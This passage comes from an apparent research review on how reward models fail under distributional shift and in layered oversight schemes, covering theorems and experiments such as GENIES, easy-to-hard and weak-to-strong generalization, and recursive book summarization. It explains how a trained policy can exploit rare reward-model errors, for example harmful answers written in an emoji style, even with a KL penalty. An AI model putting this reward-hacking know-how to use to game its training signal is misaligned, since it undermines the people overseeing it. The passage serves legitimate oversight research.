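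If D gives every possible case some probability, it is safe once ε is small enough, because the reward model must then be accurate everywhere. But the required ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 7 in 100 million. Among the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470, so no feasible amount of training could make the error small enough.

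When ε is fixed in advance, many distributions are unsafe. For any bad policy whose outputs make up less than ε of D, a reward model can give those outputs the highest possible score and match the true reward everywhere else. This reward model has an average error below ε, but the bad policy maximizes it.

Fluri and colleagues describe a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot could phrase a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. Suppose 1 in 10,000 training examples uses the emoji style. A reward model whose only mistake is giving these answers the top score instead of the bottom one has an average error of 0.01%. A policy trained against it could still learn to answer every dangerous request in the emoji style.

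Choosing the training data more carefully may not be enough. If there are 100 harmful styles with no overlap, at least one of them makes up 1% of the data or less, however developers divide it. With ε at 1%, no training distribution is safe. For policies trained without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also derived a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies exactly when it is safe. But working out the inequalities requires the true reward function, and developers train a reward model because they don't have it.

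When training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, a distribution that covers everything is again safe for a small enough ε, but the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy will have lower regret than the starting one. The penalty makes failures harder to construct because the false reward has to outweigh it, so the reward model must make a larger mistake on a rarer set of outputs. Failures are still possible at any penalty strength if the outputs of some worst possible policy are rare enough in D.

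The same holds for RLHF with its KL penalty. If the starting policy gives a response with probability p, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p). For a response with a probability of one in a million and β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.7 points. If the reward model overrates that response by 3 points, a policy can score higher by always giving it, even after the penalty, yet the mistake adds only 3 millionths of a point to the average training error. As a response becomes rarer, the penalty grows slowly, while the response's contribution to the training error shrinks in proportion to its probability. Fluri and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix of prompts, RLHF is unsafe whenever each prompt has some bad response that the starting policy gives rarely enough.

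These theorems concern the worst reward model that fits the data and a policy that exploits it fully. Fluri and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward model, and they call their results only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. In a layered scheme, even the theorems' assumption that the reward model has low error on its training data is in doubt, because low measured error at level 2 only means that the model agrees with assisted judgments.

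### Correcting the shift by reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF can go wrong even with unlimited training data, and even when the prompts and people's preferences stay the same and only the policy's responses change. As the number of comparisons of responses by the starting policy, π_1, grows, the reward model's parameters approach the values that best fit those responses. The values that best fit the responses of a later policy, π_i, are generally different. The parameters are then an inconsistent estimate of those later values, meaning that they do not approach them even as the data grow without limit.

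The two sets of values differ because no reward model can represent human preferences exactly, and the closest approximation depends on which responses are common. Fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² shows the problem. The line that fits best between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6, which gives 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. More data between 0 and 1 would not correct this. But if the data include a few points between 1 and 2, giving those points more weight produces a line that fits better there.

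Ackermann and colleagues do the same with comparisons. They multiply the loss on each comparison by an importance weight,

w = [π_i(y_chosen) · π_i(y_rejected)] / [π_1(y_chosen) · π_1(y_rejected)]

where each π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y to the prompt. A pair of responses that the later policy would produce five times as often counts five times as much. With these weights, the average loss on old comparisons equals, in expectation, the loss on new ones. The reward model can therefore approach the best parameters for π_i without any new labels.

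The correction works only if π_1 could have produced every response that π_i produces. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they never assign a response a probability of exactly zero. But a finite sample contains very few of the possible responses, and reweighting cannot add the missing ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that incomplete coverage is typical of high-dimensional problems.

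A theorem by Ackermann and colleagues shows what large weights cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted model's loss on π_i's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

W · [4 · R_N + M · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)]

Here N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest weight, M is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_N measures how easily the reward model can fit noise. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so if the largest weight is 10 times as big, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

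In experiments, the team alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the same reweighted comparisons. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment. On a summarization task, it preferred the summaries of a one-billion-parameter model to reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard RLHF and 73.6% of the time with the new method. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller. For example, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the summarization win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

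Much of the gain came from a separate change to the KL penalty, which after each round kept the policy close to its latest version instead of the original one. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights in the language-model experiments were also far from those in the theorem, because the team raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. This turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. Raw weights for long responses can be much larger than a million, so some correction remained, but the results support the whole procedure better than they support the theory of reweighting. The team did use unmodified weights in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method came close to the best policy in three rounds while standard training stalled.

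The method corrects only for changes in the policy. In the full formula, the probabilities of the prompt and of the human preference cancel because both are assumed to stay the same. A new level brings prompts that may not appear in the old data, and often a new standard for judging responses.

Reweighting can do harm if the standard changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a pair of examples in which the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the old standard counts inputs as good up to 0.7, bad from 0.7 to 0.9, and good again above 0.9. The model can only pick a cutoff and approve everything below it. The best cutoff on the old data is 0.7, which gets 10% of inputs wrong. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9 and the standard stays the same, this cutoff gets every one wrong, while reweighting moves the cutoff to 1 and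 gets every one right. But if the new standard makes inputs above 0.9 bad, reweighting gets every one wrong and the old cutoff gets every one right. Both cases have the same old labels and the same new inputs.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal accuracy

Developers often have plenty of new outputs but no trusted labels for them, and without further assumptions they can't estimate the reward model's accuracy on those outputs. Suppose a reward model approves 900 of 1,000 new programs, all of which call a library function that no training program used. If the function closes the files it opens, all 1,000 programs are sound and the reward model is 90% accurate, but if it leaves them open, all 1,000 are flawed and the accuracy is 10%.

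| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs approved | 900 | 900 |
| Programs that are sound | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 90% | 10% |

The programs, the old labels and the reward model's scores are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which is wrong by 40 percentage points in either world. A single trusted label would be enough to show which world is the real one.

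Ben-David and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no learning method can guarantee success on the new data. They place the old data on the odd-numbered points along a line, all labeled 0, and the new data on the even-numbered points, which might be all 1 or all 0. A learner sees the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. The same labeling rule can apply to both datasets, because no point occurs in both. The old and new points lie so close together that a test comparing their shares in any interval would detect almost no shift.

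This applies to estimating accuracy as well as to learning. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that one can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs only if one's assumptions determine the correct labels for those inputs. This is true even if one knows everything about the old data and how often each new input occurs.

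Plausible assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose a reward model rejects programs that trigger a compiler warning and approves the rest. Of 1,000 old programs, 500 were flawed and 500 were sound. Warnings appeared for 300 of the flawed programs and 50 of the sound ones, so the model's error rate was 25%. Among 1,000 new programs, only 200 trigger warnings.

One explanation is that the chance of a flaw is the same as before, both for programs with a warning and for programs without one. Then about 246 of the 800 approved programs are flawed, and the overall error rate is about 27.5%. Another explanation is that flawed and sound programs trigger warnings at the same rates as before, but the writer now produces only 200 flawed programs. Then 80 of the approved programs are flawed, and the error rate is 16%. The new data fit both explanations perfectly. Garg and colleagues use a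 similar pair of explanations to show that no single estimation method works for every kind of shift. Their own estimator was still two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on a range of image and text datasets.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists assumptions that researchers use to make estimation possible. Some researchers assume they know how common each label is in the new data, and others assume that the classifier is calibrated there. For a level-2 reward model, developers would need to know how many of the new programs are flawed in the first case, and that the scores remain trustworthy in the second, but these are the things they were hoping to find out.

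Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detector trained only on familiar data can work for every kind of new data, even if it only has to flag unfamiliar inputs and not estimate accuracy. If familiar and new data overlap, the same input could have come from either. Even if they don't overlap, a finite sample doesn't show exactly where the familiar data end.

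*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches less pessimistic conclusions by letting the number of training examples depend on the distribution instead of fixing it in advance. Detection then becomes learnable if a gap of some minimum width separates the new data from the old, or if the two do not overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough. Even a perfect detector would flag all 1,000 programs in both world A and world B, so developers would know to check the reward model but not whether it was wrong.

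### What the worst case leaves open

The impossibility proofs consider every labeling or reward model that fits the available data, however strange, but real neural networks favor some patterns over others. A reward model that has learned to penalize bomb-making instructions in plain English may also penalize the same instructions with emoji between the words, if it represents the two versions similarly. This is compatible with the theorems, but they provide no way to confirm it from the training data alone.

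In the measurements described earlier, the reward model trained on broad chat data had an error rate 1.3 times as high in new domains as in familiar ones. For the model trained on mathematics, it was 21 times as high. If the new domains contain comparisons that never occurred in training, the coverage bound sets no useful limit on the error of either model.

Those figures also come from fixed test sets, while training pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one response in a million. A test on 10,000 random responses has about a 1% chance of including one. A training run that samples several million responses will probably produce a few, and each will earn a high reward.

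## Experiments that test one reward model on unfamiliar or harder tasks

The theorems do not show how real reward models behave on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can measure this only where they know the right answers, so they train a reward model on one task that people can label and test it on another. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare such tests to the wind tunnels in which engineers try out aircraft parts. They argue that if a reward model trained on simple mathematics can judge university-level mathematics, it is more likely to judge even harder problems correctly. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the step from simple to university-level mathematics resembles the step from there to harder problems.

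### Judging history after training on code

Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of tasks, each with one task for training and one for testing. Each comparison within a task has one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. For many tasks, the team asked ChatGPT to write the worse response and make it hard to recognize as worse. The reward model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an early language model from Meta.

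In many of the pairs, the training and test tasks are very different. After training on Python problems, the reward model picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. After training on easy pattern-completion puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones. To separate poor generalization from a lack of knowledge, the team also divided each score by the accuracy the same model reached after training on the test task itself. By this measure, the Python-trained model scored 87% on history, which implies that training directly on history gave about 97% accuracy. It scored 96% on programming problems in a made-up version of Python with altered syntax.

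These results suggest that the model had learned a general idea of what it means to follow an instruction. To check, the team built a second group of tests, each aimed at a particular way of getting that idea wrong. One instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned such a reward. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, the model still preferred the right one. It also preferred responses that repeated common human misconceptions and errors of reasoning.

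The history test could not have exposed any of this, because the response that follows the instruction in an ordinary history question is also accurate, helpful and typical of what a well-informed person would write. A reward model that had learned to recognize any one of these qualities would have scored well. The $100 offer separates these qualities, so the model's score depends on which one it learned.

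### Predictable text and good text

Clymer and colleagues found that the reward model's choices closely followed a rule that needs no training on comparisons at all. The rule uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of n tokens, where the model gave the i-th token a probability of p_i,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p_i)

The rule is to pick the response with the lower perplexity given the instruction, which is the more predictable one. A response has a perplexity of 4, for example, if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in four.

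Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's performance had a correlation of 0.7 with this rule's performance. The reward model matched the rule, which nobody had trained it to follow, in 70% of the test comparisons and matched the correct labels in 66%.

Predictability is a good guide to quality on ordinary tasks, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right. In the training tasks for the first group of tests, simply choosing the more predictable response picked the better one 78% of the time. Even a reward model that had not learned to assess instruction-following could therefore have kept most of its accuracy when moved from code to history. The high scores on distant tasks were misleading because the same shortcut still worked when the subject changed.

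The cause of the resemblance is less clear. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, stand out more to a pretrained model, but they call their evidence for this weak. They also found only limited support for the explanation that the model learned the shortcut because it worked in training. That explanation predicts that the model would copy the rule's mistakes most often where the rule had been most accurate in training, and they found only a weak correlation (0.2). Lack of ability does not explain the resemblance, since the model could reach nearly 100% on most test tasks after training on them directly. The reward model also started with no built-in preference for predictable text, because its final layer began with random values and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels would have reversed its choices.

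Increasing model size from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the distant tasks but not, on average, on the tests aimed at particular misunderstandings. The larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the low-perplexity rule. Model size made little difference to where the models failed. Accuracy across the 69 shifts had a correlation of 0.90 between the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models, so a developer could use a smaller model to look for weak spots with less compute. All these models were within a factor of ten in size, and the pattern may not extend to much larger ones.

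### Equal on familiar data, unequal elsewhere

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the harder shifts into a benchmark and tried several ways of training on them. The usual method, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, reached 94% on comparisons like the training data. Mass Mean Shift reached only 86%. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, then scores new responses by how well they line up with it.

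The order reversed on the unfamiliar tasks, where Mass Mean Shift improved on the low-perplexity rule by 12% and LoRA by 4%. The team measured improvement as a share of what the model could achieve, so the best possible result was about 48%. A developer who picked a method by its accuracy on familiar data would have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even Mass Mean Shift performed close to or below random guessing on 6 of the 15 shifts.

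The LoRA model's confidence also matched its accuracy poorly. The team sorted the model's predictions into five bands by stated confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The typical gap was 37 percentage points, compared with 30 for Mass Mean Shift.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison, between ordinary reward models and the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On data like the training set, the two kinds performed about equally, with the ordinary model doing better in 52% of experiments. On datasets from other sources, the ordinary model did better in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

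Lin and colleagues also separated the effects of new prompts and new responses, which usually occur together. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. To change only the responses, they kept the prompts and had newer models answer them. The implicit reward models did worse in both cases.

The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model for two further rounds on new prompts, using one kind of reward model or the other to label its responses. The language model beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary reward model and in 11.1% when trained with the implicit one. Standard tests on familiar data had given little reason to expect this gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* later found the even sharper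 drops described above.

### Training on easy problems to judge hard ones

A layered scheme has to work on harder problems as well as distant subjects, and the early results on harder problems were more encouraging. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) started from the same assumption as recursive reward modeling, that judging a solution is easier than producing one. If so, an evaluator trained on easy problems might stay useful on problems its trainers could not label.

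Researchers used MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They provided solutions for the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, to simulate problems whose answers nobody knows. They trained language models to solve the easy problems and evaluators to check solutions to them. Some evaluators scored the final answer, some scored each step, and some did both.

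Scoring individual steps is a plausible way to make a reward model trained on easier problems work on harder ones. A whole solution to a level-5 problem may be unlike any level-2 solution, but many of its steps are ordinary algebra, so the inputs shift less when the model scores steps than when it scores whole solutions. Recursion relies on a similar hope at a larger scale, that hard evaluations can be broken into familiar ones.

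The evaluators helped most when they chose among many attempts. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the team chose the answer by a vote weighted by each solution's score. This beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test set, while plain majority voting over 256 attempts had reached at most 46.0%. Picking only the highest-scoring solution worked less well than the weighted vote. Sun and colleagues suspect overoptimization, since a single overrated solution can then decide the result, whereas in a vote it needs support from others with the same answer.

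Training a policy on the evaluator's scores is closer to what a layered scheme requires, and it produced small gains on hard problems. Sun and colleagues report percentages, which can be converted to the counts below because they imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. In one series of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 32 hard problems before reinforcement learning and 39 afterwards, when the evaluator had scored its work on both easy and hard questions. Training only on easy questions with known final answers, without the evaluator, brought it to 37. On easy problems, by contrast, the number solved rose from 67 to 108.

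In a second series, with better training solutions, the number of hard problems solved rose from 39 to 42. With a repeated form of DPO, the model solved 42 hard problems when it practiced only on easy questions, but 28 when the team added hard questions, for which the evaluator was the only source of reward. Its accuracy on easy problems also fell, so the training procedure may be part of the cause. With another algorithm, PPO, the model still solved 42 when hard questions were included. The evaluators could pick out better solutions to hard problems, but these runs provide little evidence that a policy can learn much hard mathematics from their scores.

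Results on programming problems were similar. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each harder problem, and an evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose the one it rated highest. With this method, the model solved 10.7% of interview-style problems, compared with 6.0% when it wrote only one program. On competition problems, the hardest group, it solved three out of 100 instead of one.

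### How much easy labels can teach

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much worse easy training data is than hard training data. They studied models that answer questions, not reward models, so their results bear on evaluators only indirectly. But they varied difficulty more systematically than Sun and colleagues did, sorting questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures, and always testing on the hard questions.

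Their main quantity is the supervision gap recovered:

(accuracy with easy training − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy with hard training − accuracy with no training)

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy examples has then recovered 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap. Because the ratio does not depend on the size of the gap, 80% could also mean 1.6 points out of 2.

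For Meta's Llama-2-70b, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. The model needed only eight or ten examples in its prompt. On college-level science questions, high-school examples worked as well as college ones. Other training methods mostly gave similar results, and the share recovered did not fall as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

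Ten high-school questions could not have taught the model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge from pretraining and that the examples brought it out, largely regardless of their difficulty. The effect weakened when the examples were much easier than the test questions. Eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

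Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be the better choice because people make fewer mistakes when they label it. In one experiment, hard examples were mislabeled at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a model trained on the easy examples did better even on hard questions. A developer in a layered scheme faces a similar choice, since the labels at level 2 come from people who rely on an assistant. It may be safer to train on reliable level-1 labels and let the model generalize. However, the experiment varied only the number of wrong labels, and an assistant's systematic mistakes may do more damage than the same number of scattered errors.

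This work gives some reason for optimism. A reward model is a slightly adjusted language model that was already trained on a great deal of text about hard subjects. If a few thousand easy comparisons are enough to train it to favor correct answers, it could correctly judge answers that the people who trained it could not. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern across four datasets and several model families, and they conclude that supervising such systems may be easier than researchers had thought.

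These studies could only use test tasks that people could label. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results may not carry over to questions that almost no amount of human effort could settle, such as open problems in science. When people know the answers, they have usually written about them, and the model may have been trained on that text. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some of their test questions were in the pretraining data.

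Easy-to-hard tests have a problem similar to the one in the history test. On any question that people can label reliably, the correct answer is nearly always the one a well-informed person would give. A reward model that had learned to recognize what such a person would say would pass every easy-to-hard test so far and fail only on work that people can't judge reliably. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all 69 of their distribution shifts just by imitating human judgments. They suggest testing on tasks where models already outperform people but the answers are known, such as predicting the next word of a text.

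### When a weaker model supplies the labels

The experiments up to this point used labels that were mostly correct. At higher levels of a layered scheme the labels come partly from a less capable system, and Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, combined that problem with distributional shift. Their setup, known as weak-to-strong generalization, trains a strong model on a weak model's labels:

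1. Train a small reward model, the teacher, on the correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. Let the teacher label the other half. Each label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the first response is better.
3. Train a larger reward model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. Test both on new comparisons from the same dataset, and on other datasets that neither has seen.

Three of the six datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness, and the students were tested only within the category they had trained on. The Llama teacher had 1 billion parameters and the Llama student had 8 billion. The teacher from Alibaba's Qwen family had 1.7 billion and the Qwen student had 8 billion.

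Most earlier work had asked whether the student beats its teacher on familiar data. Le and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the raw gain, and add two quantities. The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset. The net transfer score starts from that second gain and subtracts any loss on familiar data:

net transfer = out-of-distribution gain − max(0, −raw gain)

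In a method called SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons and the weak one then picks the label. A Llama student trained this way beat its teacher by 9.95 percentage points on an unfamiliar dataset but fell 15.67 points behind on the familiar one. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives its net transfer score, −5.72.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls a student's internal representations toward the quirks of that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before training and penalizes the student for drifting away from it:

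L = L_labels + λ · D

Here L_labels is the usual loss on the teacher's labels, and D is the average squared difference between the internal states of the student and the frozen copy as they process a response. The best λ was 0.0001, the smallest of the three values tested, so a weak penalty was enough. The penalty added about 14% to the training time.

The table shows the results for students trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness. Each figure is the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points.

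| Student and method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain training | +1.71 | +1.46 | +4.80 |
| Llama, anchored | +3.57 | +8.19 | +7.93 |
| Qwen, plain training | −3.06 | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Qwen, anchored | +0.33 | −2.61 | +4.69 |

The last row shows the failure that the paper's title describes. The anchored Qwen student did slightly better than its teacher on the familiar dataset, so a developer who checked only there would have considered it a modest success. On Anthropic Helpful, it was 2.61 points worse than its much smaller teacher. Anchoring had improved the student on the familiar dataset but made it worse on Anthropic Helpful, and neither changing the penalty's strength nor applying it to other layers removed the failure.

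Such reversals were rare, however. Across 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset, the student with plain training beat its teacher in 22, tied in one and fell behind by 0.04 points in another. With anchoring, it beat its teacher in 23. Results on familiar data could also be misleading in the opposite direction. A Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback scored 0.41 points below its teacher on UltraFeedback but 3.61 points above it on HelpSteer3.

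A student can outperform its teacher on unfamiliar data and still do poorly, because the data is unfamiliar to the teacher too. Le and colleagues therefore also measured how far each student fell short of what a strong model can achieve with correct labels. With plain training, the average shortfall was 1.01 points on familiar data and 6.37 points on unfamiliar data. They attribute only 1.15 of the 6.37 points to the teacher's labels. The other 5.22 points, about four-fifths of the shortfall, would have remained even if every label had been correct. Anchoring reduced the part caused by the teacher's labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points but left the rest.

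In these experiments, changing the dataset did far more harm than using weak labels. This is a problem for layered schemes that focus on making each level's labels more accurate, because correct labels for the wrong distribution still leave most of the error. It is uncertain how far the result generalizes, because the teachers here had trained on correct labels from the same dataset they went on to label. An assistant at level 2 labels work it was never trained to judge, so its labels would probably be worse.

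Some of the remaining 5.22 points may not be errors in the usual sense. Le and colleagues note that their datasets differ simultaneously in prompts, response style, annotator instructions and what the annotators wanted. If one group of annotators preferred long, thorough answers and another preferred brief ones, no reward model could satisfy both without knowing whose preferences to apply. That would be concept shift, and keeping a model's representations close to the original would not correct it.

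Simpler methods than anchoring also helped. Keeping the student's parameters, instead of its internal states, close to their original values raised the Llama student's gain on UltraFeedback to 9.03 points, compared with 7.93 from anchoring. On Anthropic Helpful, the gain was only 4.16, about half as much. Stopping the training early gave 3.80 and 6.26 points on the two datasets, still better than plain training. Preserving what a model learned in pretraining seems to help, which fits the view of Hase and colleagues that the pretrained model already contains most of the relevant knowledge.

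### Judging research proposals

The work that most needs layered evaluation has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. This matters in practice because AI systems that carry out such research would need a way to identify which ideas are worth pursuing.

There were no correct answers to compare against, so the team used the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defenses score well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

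At first, the researchers who rated the proposals agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of those pairs.

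The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of their scores could be distinguished from chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is more substantial. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the others.

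Fable 5 did worst on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, so for its total to be 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had been instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions but focused on this anyway, and when the team removed the question from the prompt, their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. They were applying a different standard from the researchers, consistently enough to choose the wrong proposal more often than not. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

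All of these were prompted judges, general-purpose models that worked from written instructions and had not been trained on the researchers' preferences. Their low scores measure how well a ready-made judge could stand in for an expert at a level where nobody can check the answers. They do not measure distributional shift in the way that the other experiments do, because there were no training comparisons for the 92 pairs to differ from.

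A reward model trained on researchers' choices might do better. The nearest thing to a test was putting examples of the researchers' judgments into the prompt, which helped some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others. The models' explanations suggest that the results were mixed because the models often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A trained reward model could also learn such cues, which would stop working as soon as the researchers or topics changed.

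Prompted judges are easier to correct than reward models, because deleting a question from a prompt takes seconds, while retraining a reward model requires new labels. But Baig and colleagues could see that the question made the models' judgments worse only by comparing them with human judgments, because the models' explanations sounded reasonable enough on their own.

The test may also have been unfair to both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither had enough time and effort to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection for the researchers, who had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. With more time, they might have agreed more often or changed some of the labels.

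The labels are also opinions about research that nobody has carried out, so the researchers may be wrong in some of the cases where the models disagree with them. Only running the proposed experiments would show who is right, but a judge of proposals is useful mainly because it saves people from running them all.

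## Experiments in which evaluators are stacked

In a layered scheme, one evaluator's mistakes reach the next. Experiments on a single reward model cannot show this, but a few teams have built systems with two or more levels. Some upper levels corrected errors from below, while others passed them on or added new ones.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) remains one of the closest approaches to full recursive reward modeling. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. People needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The time the team spent collecting about 100,000 labels on smaller tasks would have covered at most 2,000 books.

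The team therefore turned each book into a tree of smaller tasks:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text.
3. The process repeats until a single summary covers the whole book.

The height of a task is the number of layers of summaries beneath it. Tasks at height 0 use the book's own text, and the final summary is usually at height 3. One model does the tasks at every height. An average book produces about 200 tasks at height 0 and 20 at height 1.

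At every height, the model learned first from human-written summaries and then from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Only the text being summarized changed: at height 0, people compared two summaries of a passage from the book, and at height 1, they compared two summaries of a dozen model-written summaries that together covered about 7,000 tokens of the book.

Labelers judged each summary only against the model's direct input, so a height-1 summary that repeated a false statement from a height-0 summary counted as accurate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeler at height 1 would find a marriage proposal in the input and have no reason to doubt it. Higher-level summaries would also be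 more likely to include the mistake than the truth, because a good summary keeps the important events and a proposal matters far more to a plot than a dance.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge every summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and consulting the original when those were confusing. They chose the simpler version because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and the alternative would have complicated the software and the labelers' work. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, since the book was always available.

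Each round of training also changed the summaries at height 0, and so changed the inputs at height 1. The team called this auto-induced distributional shift and considered it most severe high in the tree, but did not measure it systematically. It found that further training at height 0 generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, but that could happen even if shift caused no problems, because clearer inputs are easier to summarize.

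For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but the average rating was well below that of human summaries. It was also significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues explain that a whole-book rating reflects errors from every height of the tree. The readers also applied a stricter test, because they could compare the summary with the story.

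Rating each summary only against its direct input can miss errors that accumulate over several rounds of summarizing. Suppose 5% of the statements in each summary misrepresent its direct input, and summaries keep true and false statements equally often. After four rounds, about 19% of the statements in the final summary are false, although labelers would still measure a 5% error rate in each round.

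To limit the shift, the team trained from the bottom up. It started with the passages beneath the first height-1 task, then added that task to form the "first subtree", and only later drew tasks from the whole tree. Training on the first subtree alone worked about as well on whole books as training on the full tree. On BookSum, a separate benchmark, the first-subtree model's summaries shared slightly more words with the reference summaries, scoring 43.2 against 41.5. This is encouraging for layered schemes, because the model did well at heights where it had never trained. But every task in the tree is to summarize a short text, so the shift between heights was probably milder than the shift from judging plot summaries to judging novels.

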